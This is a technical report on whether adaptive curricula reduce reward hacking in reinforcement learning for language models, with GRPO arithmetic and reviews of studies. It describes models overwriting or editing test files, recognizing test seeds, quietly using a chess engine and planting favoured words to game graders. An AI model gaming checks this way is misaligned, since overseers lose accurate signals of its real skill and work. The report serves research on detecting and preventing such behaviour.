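# Curriculum design against reward hacking in reinforcement learning for language models

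## Training language models on graded tasks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a numerical score, and training then makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use this method after a model has learned to predict text. They use it to teach mathematics, programming, and increasingly office work that involves software tools. If a task or its scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to score well without acquiring the intended skill, a failure that researchers call reward hacking. One possible defense is a curriculum that moves the model to harder tasks when it succeeds, moves it back when it fails, and sometimes returns it to tasks it has already passed. Whether such a curriculum reduces reward hacking is an open question, and the answer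 depends largely on what happens within a single training step.

### Policy, rollout, environment, grader, reward

The model under training is the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies these terms to language models. The situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. One complete attempt, called a *rollout*, ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. Because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities, the same prompt can produce different answers.

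A *grader* turns each rollout into a *reward*, usually a single number that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two very simple graders used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A program compared the model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, and a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. For qualities that can't be checked this way, such as the helpfulness of a reply, a second neural network can supply the score. The *pass rate* of a task is the share of rollouts that the grader rewards as successful, whether or not the model did the task as intended.

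The meaning of *environment* varies. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building startups for the research group Epoch AI, use it for the actions available to the model and the context that determines their effects. They count the prompt and the grader as parts of the task, but concede that the boundary is fuzzy. A broader definition is more convenient for studying reward hacking. It includes a task or family of tasks, the tools the model may use, and the grader, since any of these can be flawed.

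### From a single question to an agentic task

A math problem is about the simplest environment possible. The model reads one prompt and writes one response, and the grader issues one reward. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, treat the whole response as a single action, so that the task has a length of one step. (Yang and colleagues count every token as a step. The two descriptions fit the same process at different magnifications.)

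In an *agentic* task, the model acts on something outside its own text and has to deal with the consequences. One example that Barber and Denain give is fixing a bug in a software project. The environment contains a snapshot of the project's files, an operating system and the tools to work in it. Some of the project's tests fail. In a rollout, the model might list the files, read a few of them and run the tests, then edit a function and run the tests again, perhaps many times, until it declares the job finished. The grader then runs the tests and checks that they pass.

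Zhang and colleagues identify several formal differences between agentic tasks and single questions. In an agentic task, the model can take actions as well as write text, and those actions may change the environment. It sees only part of the environment at any moment, such as the files it has opened. Rewards may come for partial progress as well as for completion. The model may also be able to access the files its grade depends on, a practical difference that matters a great deal for reward hacking.

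### One training step, with numbers

Two algorithms dominate current practice, according to Yang and colleagues. The older, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict how well the model will do and compares each attempt with that prediction. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no second network and instead has the model attempt the same task several times, comparing each attempt with the others.

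Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one coding task, and the grader gives a reward of 1 to two of them and 0 to the other six. GRPO assigns attempt number i an *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of that attempt, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around the mean. The mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The two successes are 0.75 above the mean and the six failures are 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero over the group, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding.

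The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the two rewarded attempts more likely and the six unrewarded ones less likely. Every token in an attempt carries the same advantage, so the update reinforces a pointless detour in a successful attempt as much as the decisive edit, and discourages a sound idea in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that caused the failure. Training distinguishes useful steps from accidental ones only over many groups. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the model and penalizes drifting far from a reference copy of it.

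Guo and colleagues repeated this step on a large scale. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of their model, for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The same arithmetic gives quite different advantages when the number of successes changes:

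| Rewarded attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of each rewarded attempt | Advantage of each unrewarded attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

A lone success in a group of failures gets a strong push because its reward is far above the average, but the update as a whole is largest when successes and failures are evenly split. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for rewards of 0 or 1, the update from one group equals σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, multiplied by a contrast. This contrast is the average direction that would make the rewarded attempts more likely, minus the average direction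 for the unrewarded ones. Their proof omits the limit on update size and the drift penalty. In the eight-attempt example, σ is 0.433, compared with 0.5 for four successes out of eight.

The first and last rows of the table matter most for the choice of tasks. If all eight attempts pass, every score equals the mean of 1 and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula as written divides zero by zero. *AdaCuRL* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a curriculum method for reasoning models, adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage exactly zero. The same happens if all eight attempts fail. In both cases, the group gives the model no information about which attempts to favor. The parameters may still move, because the drift penalty pulls the model toward its reference copy, and Li and colleagues argue that this pull can erode reasoning ability the model has gained.

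Groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails give no training signal, and they are common. If each attempt has a probability q of earning the reward, a group of eight gives no signal with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. That is below 1% for a task the model passes half the time, but about 66% for a task it passes one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems, using the success rate of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, over 64 attempts at each problem. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Larger groups help only up to a point, since Llama solved 11.2% of the problems in either all of its attempts or none. The training recipe in *DAPO* (2025) discards groups that give no signal and samples more prompts until the batch contains only tasks with mixed results.

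The division by σ is disputed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that it weights questions unevenly according to their difficulty. Bay and Yearick estimate that on Big-Math, with very large groups, problems the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. Both versions of the formula give no learning signal when every answer in a group gets the same score. How much a model can learn from a task therefore depends on the model's current ability as well as on the task, and it changes as the model improves.

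### Curricula

A *curriculum* is a rule that decides which tasks a model trains on at each stage. The term "curriculum learning" became common in machine learning through a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, who trained neural networks on simple examples before harder ones, in an order fixed in advance. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognize regular shapes, such as squares and circles, before training it on a more varied set.

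Li and colleagues divide a curriculum into a measure of difficulty and a scheduler that decides when to move on. A person can set either one beforehand, or a program can derive it from the model's own results. Their criticism of a fixed schedule is that it ignores the current state of the model, which may spend too long on easy material and too little time on hard material. A schedule that adapts to the learner needs rules for three kinds of movement:

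- *Promotion* moves the model to harder tasks once it meets a set criterion.
- *Demotion* moves the model back to easier tasks when its results fall below a set level.
- *Revisiting* returns the model to tasks it has already passed, either to train on them or to test whether the skill remains.

One person whom Barber and Denain interviewed suggested a simple promotion rule, in which a task is dropped once its pass rate reaches around 70% and training moves on to harder ones. AdaCuRL uses a more elaborate method. Li and colleagues first estimate each problem's difficulty from the share of attempts that the untrained model gets wrong, making 100 attempts per problem in their experiments with images and text. They remove problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, sort the rest from easy to hard and divide them into equal buckets. Training starts on the easiest bucket. A running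 competence score rises when the average reward on the newest bucket is above one half and falls when the average is below one half. When the score crosses a threshold, the next bucket joins the training set.

The earlier buckets stay in the training set, so the model revisits old problems while it works on new ones. Li and colleagues chose this design because training on hard problems alone can damage performance on easy ones. The design has no demotion, so poor results delay the next bucket but do not remove the current one. Many systems described as adaptive curricula likewise include only some of the three movements, so a result for one system may be weak evidence about the others.

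### Reward hacking

An *exploit* is a way of earning reward through a flaw in the task or the grader, without doing what the task was meant to require. Reward hacking is learning or using exploits to raise reward. The problem predates reinforcement learning on language models, and its best-known example comes from a video game.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The aim, as a human player would understand it, is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of the race. Instead, the agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, knocking over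 the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

In a coding task, a model might be asked to repair a faulty function and rewarded if the project's tests pass. It could earn the reward without fixing the function by replacing each test with one that always succeeds. A November 2025 page on cheating in AI evaluations from NIST, the US standards agency, cites observations by the evaluation organization METR of models that modified tests or scoring code to get a higher score. The page also describes agents that were supposed to be fixing a bug but searched the project's version history for information about its future state.

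NIST considers a model to have cheated on an evaluation if its solution violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule and did not understand that the solution was unwelcome. The boat agent shows why this standard is sensible, since it presumably did not know what a race was.

Suppose that one of the two successes in the earlier group of eight attempts repaired the function and the other overwrote the tests. The pass rate is 25%, but only 12.5% of the attempts repaired the function. Both successes receive an advantage of +1.73, so the update makes both more likely.

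## Durable skill, shortcuts and exploits

Distinguishing the attempt that repaired the function from the one that overwrote the tests requires a standard other than the reward, and such a standard is hard to provide in most realistic tasks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment where it is easy to provide. The model must combine several given numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It writes its expression in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. Training rewards any attempt for which the test returns "true". A separate check, not used in training, compares the expression with the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues count an attempt as reward hacking if it passes the test but fails the separate check.

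### Exploits: the grader is wrong about the attempt

Editing the test file is a *replacement exploit*, because the model does it instead of honest work to earn the reward. A *bonus exploit* adds reward on top of what honest work earns, as when a model writes a good answer and includes a word that the grader happens to favor. The grader then scores the answer too high, and a check that only marks answers right or wrong would miss the problem.

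Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, apply the term to the whole policy instead of single attempts. They say reward hacking occurs when optimizing an imperfect reward leads to poor performance on the true one. They call an imperfect reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected true total. This condition is very strict, because across all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet it only if one of them is constant. The two definitions can also classify the same model differently. For example, a model that overwrites tests in 5% of its attempts and gets steadily better at the rest is hacking under Khalifa and colleagues' definition, although its true performance is rising.

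The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules, taken to reach a goal in an unintended way, with or without deceptive intent. This definition includes failed attempts to cheat. Failed attempts matter less for training, because training doesn't reinforce an exploit that earns no reward.

*Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports that a staged curriculum lowered reward hacking by 2.5% to 4.7% on four benchmarks, compared with two other reasoning models. Ten experts checked each sample for a correct final answer with clearly faulty reasoning. A model can produce such samples by luck or bad habit, even when the grader judges the answer correctly, so the result is only weak evidence about exploits. The curriculum also may not explain all of the difference, because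 the models were trained separately.

### Shortcuts: the grader is right, but the strategy fails elsewhere

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the locations. Every training label was correct, but location predicted the labels as well as shape did, so the network could not have learned from that data that shape was what mattered.

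A *shortcut* is a strategy that works on the training tasks because of an accidental regularity and fails when that regularity is absent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from reinforcement learning, in which an agent was trained to collect apples in a grid world while monsters chased it. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost one for each collision with a monster. Shields protected it but earned no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so picking up shields was useful. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant collecting fewer apples. The reward was correct throughout. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step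 episodes.

Shortcuts and exploits need different remedies. Repairing the grader removes an exploit but not a shortcut. More varied tasks can remove a shortcut, but a model that has learned to overwrite tests can do so on varied tasks too.

Researchers don't use "shortcut" and "exploit" consistently. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models simply listed which trains go east, and the grader accepted the list because it gave every train the right label. Helff and colleagues call this a "reward shortcut", but by the definitions here it is an exploit, since the task was to find a rule and the grader gave credit for something else. Their training experiment, which trained two copies of a model with different graders and kept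 everything else the same, supports that classification. With the original grader, the model increasingly gave answers that passed without stating a rule. This hardly happened with a grader that applied each answer to the same puzzle with the trains renamed.

### Four tests of durable skill

A *durable skill* is an ability that still works after the loophole is closed, the task is varied, and time or further training has passed. The idea comes from research on human learning. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe learning as a relatively permanent change that supports retention (keeping a skill over weeks or years) and transfer (using it in situations unlike the training). *Learning versus performance* (2015), a review by Soderstrom and Bjork, concludes that performance during training is often an unreliable measure of this learning. People can improve in practice and retain little, or learn something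 that practice scores don't yet show. The review covers movement and verbal learning in humans and animals, so it offers a useful distinction for language models more than evidence about them.

Four tests put the definition to work. None is sufficient alone.

Closing the loophole means repairing the known flaw and checking whether the model still succeeds. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which measures how readily models exploit test cases, shows two difficulties with this method. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary version of the benchmark, where honest solutions exist. A drop after the repair may therefore come from losing useful information as well as from losing an exploit. Making the tests read-only restored honest performance but left other exploits open, such as writing code that recognizes the test inputs.

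A fix also has to match the exploit the model uses. In Khalifa and colleagues' environment, one model with 7 billion parameters cheated in 96.3% of its attempts when it always chose its most probable next token, every time by modifying the test file. A smaller model cheated in 60.7%, always by changing the target number in the problem file. Locking the test file would have stopped only the first model's exploits.

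Varying the task catches strategies that depend on its details. When Helff and colleagues rename the trains, for example, a real rule still works but a list of names fails. But the variation has to break the regularity that the model relies on. In the stars and moons example, changing the size of the shapes would defeat a network that counts white pixels (moons are smaller), but not one that relies on location. Exploits can also carry over to new tasks. Khalifa and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on the arithmetic game also cheated on unfamiliar programming benchmarks, so a high score on a new task may just mean that the new grader has a similar flaw.

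Raising the difficulty exposes methods that work only on small or simple cases. A model that has memorized the sorted order of many short lists will fail on long ones. Harder tasks do little to expose exploits that take no extra effort as difficulty rises, such as replacing a test file instead of fixing the bug. Helff and colleagues saw more exploits on harder puzzles.

Failure on a harder task can mislead too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. In one case the tests imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so working solutions failed. The audit covered only problems that were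 hard for a strong model, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole set. But a curriculum also selects hard problems, and it demotes the model to easier ones for failing them.

Retesting later checks retention, but one low score doesn't show that a skill is gone. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on facts about fictitious people and then only on facts about new people. With one choice of new facts, recall of some of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered without more practice on them, and then slowly declined. A retest at the low point would have suggested that training had erased knowledge the model still had. Shah and colleagues provisionally propose that a model is capable of a task if brief tuning brings it to good performance much faster than learning from scratch. Hidden but recoverable facts would meet that standard,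 but they don't count as durable skill, which has to work without a refresher. A good retest score is also ambiguous, because exploits and memorized answers can last as long as skills.

All four tests need a trustworthy way to score results. The *audited pass rate* is the pass rate on a separate check that the known exploits fail. This check is exact in the Countdown-Code environment, but elsewhere its reliability depends on how complete the list of known exploits is.

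### Hard cases

Palisade Research's *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) reported that some reasoning models, told to win against a chess engine, often hacked the game instead of playing it. A later experiment, in Hoang's *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026), is harder to classify. It repeated a test by Dean Valentine that tells OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra that it is "being evaluated on your ability to play chess", and in which only a win scores. The model used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed using the engine in its final answer.

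Hoang suspected that "your ability" could reasonably mean more than one thing to a model trained to use tools, and linked the phrase to a short file that defined it. The file described ability as the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, but didn't forbid the engine. In five games with this definition, the model never used the engine and lost every time. Hoang then tried 41 wordings three times each and ran fresh tests of the five most promising. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten, with one win and nine losses. With "your own knowledge" in a linked file, the model used the engine in three games in ten.

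Hoang takes this as a reason to distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking one. The experiment is small and covers one model on one task, but the change from 20 in 20 to 0 in 5 is too large to be chance. Brendan Long replied that the finding doesn't help users much in practice, because they can't try every phrasing to find one that works and need to know beforehand that the model will do what they intended.

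Blame matters less for training. If the designer wanted to measure the model's own chess, using the engine was an exploit under the original wording, regardless of what the model understood. The pass rate was 95%, but the model won none of the five games it played without the engine against that opponent under the full definition. A curriculum that relied on the pass rate would have promoted the model. The easiest fix was to change the prompt, which is part of the environment.

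In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) train models on 400 kinds of automatically generated problem, including sorting a list of numbers. They acknowledge that anyone who just needed a sorted list would run a sorting program. Their purpose is to train the reasoning behind sorting, much as a teacher has pupils multiply by hand when a calculator would be quicker. Running a program would therefore be an exploit in this exercise, even though it would be sensible in ordinary work. Zeng and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by not letting the model run code. If an environment offered the tool without instructions on whether to use it, the flaw would be in the environment, and penalizing the model for using the tool might teach it a bad habit.

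A model can get a benchmark task right by recalling a memorized answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Given a fragment of one task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. Given only the first 60% of each question in the benchmark MATH-500, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B accurately completed the rest for more than half of the questions.

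A recalled answer can be correct, and grading it as correct is then not an error. Recall is best treated as a shortcut, since it works only if the model has met the task before. A model can also find the answer during the attempt, say by searching the web. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call this "solution contamination" and separate it from "grader gaming", which exploits the scoring system. This report counts both as exploits, because each takes advantage of a flaw in the environment to avoid the intended work. Blocking the web prevents the search but not recall, which can be detected only by testing the model on tasks it hasn't seen. If a curriculum repeats identical tasks, its scores may therefore measure memory.

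A test suite may check so little that it would accept a bad repair. If a model passes it with a correct repair, there is no exploit, because the grader is right about that attempt. For a small bug, fixing it may be the shortest way to pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. When the model couldn't see the reference fix, 31% of the patches that passed matched it.

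Wrong code could have produced the same pass. Rajan also examined 873 test-passing attempts from the data used to train an open coding agent, all of which differed from the reference fix. A reviewing model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. With a second model's review included, the share was 6.4% if both models had to agree and 10.5% if either verdict was enough. No person checked the labels. One of the wrong fixes recognized the random seeds in the tests and returned prepared answers. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 required components, which could have been an honest mistake. Both counted as successes in the training data, so the agent learned from them whether they were cheating or mistakes.

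### The argument for adaptive curricula

The case for using an adaptive curriculum against reward hacking depends on five premises:

1. Exploits spread when honest work earns little reward.
2. A curriculum can keep honest success within reach.
3. Passing a level shows that the model has the skill.
4. Revisiting earlier tasks preserves skill and exposes exploits.
5. Enough of the tasks separate skill from shortcuts and have graders that score them correctly.

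If all five hold, training with such a curriculum should produce less reward hacking and more durable skill than the same training without it.

Premise 1 is the reason to control difficulty. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) points out that an exploit on a hard prompt is often the only rewarded attempt in its group, which gives it an advantage of +2.65 in a group of eight. If four honest attempts also succeed, the exploit's advantage falls to about +0.77, and each of those honest attempts has the same advantage. But if models adopt exploits just as readily when honest attempts often succeed, perhaps because cheating is quicker, easier tasks won't help much.

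Premise 2 concerns the *honest success rate*, p, which is the probability that an attempt to do the task as intended succeeds. Even if a low p encourages exploits, a curriculum is useful only if it can raise p. Zeng and colleagues designed their problems so that solving a harder one involves the ability to solve an easier one. For example, a model that can sort eleven numbers can sort ten. It is less obvious what such an easier version of a bug in a large software project would be.

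The third premise is about what a promotion means. Suppose a model uses a replacement exploit that always works in a share e of its attempts and works honestly in the rest. Its pass rate is then

e + (1 − e)p

The pass rate is 90% both when e = 0.5 and p = 0.8 and when e = 0.9 and p = 0. Zeng and colleagues treat a model as proficient at a level once it reaches 90% accuracy, which is reasonable in their setting, where programs check the answers and the model can't run code. In an agentic environment with editable tests, the same rule could promote a model with no honest ability to harder tasks, where it would still have the exploit.

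Premise 4 contains two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that early skills last through later training. If they don't, a model might return to old tasks with a low p and a fresh incentive to cheat. The second is that revisiting tasks exposes exploits. This requires something to have changed since the last visit, such as a repaired grader or a new version of the task, because returning to the same task with the same flaw only rewards the exploit again.

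Premise 5 supports premises 3 and 4, because neither a pass nor a retest means much if a shortcut or an exploit earns full marks everywhere. It also limits the argument to cases where there are enough well-graded tasks, in the right places, to reveal what the model has learned from the flawed ones. Not every grader has to be correct, and if every grader always were, there would be no exploits for a curriculum to prevent. How many well-graded tasks are enough is an empirical question.

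Curricula could still be useful if one premise failed. Premises 1 and 2 alone would support the modest claim that honest attempts get a larger share of the reinforcement, but not the claim that a model at the top level has the skills of all the levels below. If a curriculum raises the ordinary pass rate in an experiment, reward hacking may have fallen or risen, and the experimenters cannot tell which unless they also measured an audited pass rate.

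## Why exploits spread during training

An exploit spreads when attempts that use it earn more reward, on average, than attempts that don't. According to Premise 1, this happens most readily when honest work earns little. Simple arithmetic supports the premise for replacement exploits. Bonus exploits differ because a small bonus can matter most when honest work nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

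### How far ahead an exploit gets

The following illustrative calculation covers a single task and leaves out much of what happens in a real training run. In each attempt, the language model either works honestly, succeeding with probability p, or uses an exploit. The assumptions are that the exploit is still rare, p stays fixed, and the group of attempts is large.

Take a replacement exploit that always earns a reward of 1, such as overwriting the tests. An honest attempt earns p on average, so the exploit leads by 1 − p. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Since nearly every attempt is honest, this is about √(p(1 − p)), and the normalized lead is

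(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

The result is 2 when p is 0.2, 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.33 when p is 0.9. A curriculum that raised honest success from 20% to 90% would therefore cut the exploit's lead to a sixth of its original size, but the exploit would still be ahead, as it is at every value of p below 1.

A bonus exploit leaves the chance of honest success unchanged. Suppose the total reward is (1 − w) times the task reward plus w times a bonus, with w = 0.1. An attempt that collects the bonus leads by w, whatever the value of p. The standard deviation of the other rewards is (1 − w)√(p(1 − p)), so the normalized lead is

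w / ((1 − w)√(p(1 − p)))

This is about 0.22 when p is 0.5, but about 1.1 when p is 0.01 or 0.99.

| Honest success rate p | Replacement exploit: lead | Replacement exploit: normalized lead | Bonus exploit: lead | Bonus exploit: normalized lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.95 | 0.1 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
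| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.12 |

(With only eight attempts, a rewarded attempt can't lead an unrewarded one by more than 3.02, so the 9.95 applies only to large groups.)

A small bonus can strongly influence training when every attempt in a group completes the task. Suppose all eight attempts succeed and one also contains a word that the grader favors. That attempt earns 1.0 and the other seven earn 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies this difference, so the attempt with the word gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone success among seven failures. If only four attempts complete the task and one of them contains the word, it gets +1.16 and the other three successes get +0.94. The bonus still helps, but most of the update now favors completing the task.

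Making a very hard task easier weakens both replacement and bonus exploits until the model succeeds about half the time. If the task gets easier still, replacement exploits keep weakening but bonus exploits grow stronger. Bonus exploits are weakest when p(1 − p) is largest, where p is the model's success rate, and some curricula use this quantity to select tasks.

The result for replacement exploits doesn't depend on dividing by the standard deviation, since the plain lead of 1 − p also shrinks as p rises. The result for bonus exploits does depend on it, because without the division the lead is 0.1 at every level of difficulty. The division doesn't always favor exploits, since it enlarges a small bonus but shrinks a very large one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three algorithms on a reward with an extreme exploitable component. It reports that, in a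 model with 2 billion parameters, GRPO was slower to exploit that component than RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others. The paper attributes this to GRPO's normalization, which dilutes extreme rewards.

How fast an exploit spreads also depends on how common it already is. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) describes GRPO as a kind of natural selection, in which behaviors that score above average become more common. In the paper's simplest case, the model chooses between two behaviors, and a share e of its attempts use the exploit. Each step changes the log-odds of the exploit in proportion to e(1 − e) times its normalized lead in score. The factor e(1 − e) is 0 if the model never uses the exploit, about 0.01 when 1% of attempts use it, and 0.25 when half do. Training therefore can't reinforce an exploit that the model never produces, and one that it does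 produce spreads slowly at first and fastest when about half of attempts use it.

Rad and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a grader's random mistakes slow learning but don't change its final outcome, as long as the grader accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. This offers little protection against an exploit, which relies on a systematic mistake that any attempt can repeat.

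The illustration holds p fixed, which is its least realistic assumption. Real training also reinforces honest attempts that succeed, which tends to raise p and shrink a replacement exploit's lead. Whether the exploit takes over depends on whether it spreads faster than p rises. With a bonus exploit, the same progress eventually makes the tasks too easy, and the bonus gains influence unless training moves on to harder ones.

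### Prime Intellect's planted word

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) tested a bonus exploit. The company, which develops reinforcement learning software, trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. The model had to write a short piece of prose under precise rules. The published example was about the benefits of exercise and had nine rules, including no commas, no capital letters and exactly five sentences. A program checked each response against the rules and issued a visible reward. The total reward combined this with a hidden reward for any response containing the word "silver", using the same formula as the bonus exploit above. The prompt never mentioned the hidden reward, and the company doesn't give its weight.

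Prime Intellect kept the prompt and the hidden reward the same and changed how the visible reward scored the rules:

| What earned the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps until the hidden reward reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every check | Stayed near 0 | 38 |
| Passing the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
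| Average over seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the visible reward was out of reach, more slowly when the model already had all of it, and most slowly when the model could still improve at the visible task. Prime Intellect explains this as a competition between the visible reward and a side reward. Each attempt carries very little information about what to change, and if the model doesn't use it to earn more of the visible reward, it will use it to earn the side reward.

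The order of the five results fits the arithmetic for bonus exploits. The results are mixed for premise 1, because "silver" also spread quickly in the two cases where honest work earned full marks. A curriculum that kept a model on tasks it had already mastered would have helped this exploit spread.

The difference between 51 and 58 steps is small, and the company reports no repeated runs of these five settings. In a separate experiment, a run of the same model without any added instructions took 64 steps, so differences of a few steps may be noise. The two slowest settings were also the only ones that gave partial credit for several checks, so the benefit could have come from partial credit instead of difficulty. "Silver" reached 50% within 100 steps in all five settings, so none of them prevented the exploit.

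The explanation is uncertain too. By default, the training software that Prime Intellect documents subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If the study used the default, the bonus had the same lead in all five settings, and the normalized figures above can't explain the order. Something else in training, such as the optimizer, may have had a similar effect, though the study doesn't test this. Adam and other common optimizers divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which would magnify a small signal when there is no larger one.

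In another of the company's experiments, a rule against an exploit made the exploit easier to learn. The researchers added a check that no word in the response could contain the letter "v", as "silver" does. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the check limited how high the visible reward could climb. Once the visible reward leveled off, only the hidden reward was left to improve.

Instructions in the prompt had inconsistent effects. When the 1-billion-parameter model was told not to write about metals or metallic colors, the exploit took off at step 41 instead of step 64, perhaps because mentioning metals made "silver" more likely to come up. When the model was told it could optimize for any scoring pattern, the exploit took off at step 51. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the ban again sped up the exploit, from step 66 to step 53, but the permission kept it from taking off within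 100 steps.

In runs where the exploit took hold, Prime Intellect saw the word stay nearly absent, then climb to about half of the responses over roughly 20 steps, and then remain common. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the word becoming established. This timing is expected, since the variance of any yes-or-no reward is e(1 − e), where e is the share of responses that earn it, and this peaks when e is one half. The result does match the pattern of growth that Rad and colleagues derive.

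The exploit in this study was artificial. Adding "silver" to a paragraph takes almost no effort and usually does little harm to the rest of the work, unlike most ways of cheating on a software task. The model was also tiny by current standards. Prime Intellect has a commercial interest in such research and published the results with an offer of free runs on its own training service. But it also released the environment, and a run took 30 minutes and cost $0.64, so other researchers can check the findings cheaply.

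### Rare and difficult exploits

An exploit that is very rare before training can still spread, though more slowly. Prime Intellect tested this with a different task, writing an open-ended story about an ancient forest with no other rules. It trained separate models to use one hidden word each. "Forgotten", which appeared in 7.81% of the untrained model's stories, reached 50% in 11 steps. "Midnight", which started at 1.56%, took 18 steps, "ocean", at 0.47%, took 44, and "copper", at 0.31%, took 45. The rarest word, "Tuesday", started at 0.16% and reached 47.7% by step 100, when it was still becoming more common.

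With 128 stories per step, a word with a frequency of 0.16% initially appears about once every five steps, which was enough for it to spread. The company concludes that any probability above zero is unsafe, a broad claim to base on six words. Its frequency estimates for the rarest words are also rough. The percentages match counts of one, two and three in 640 stories, and if that is how the company obtained them, the order of "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" depends on a few occurrences.

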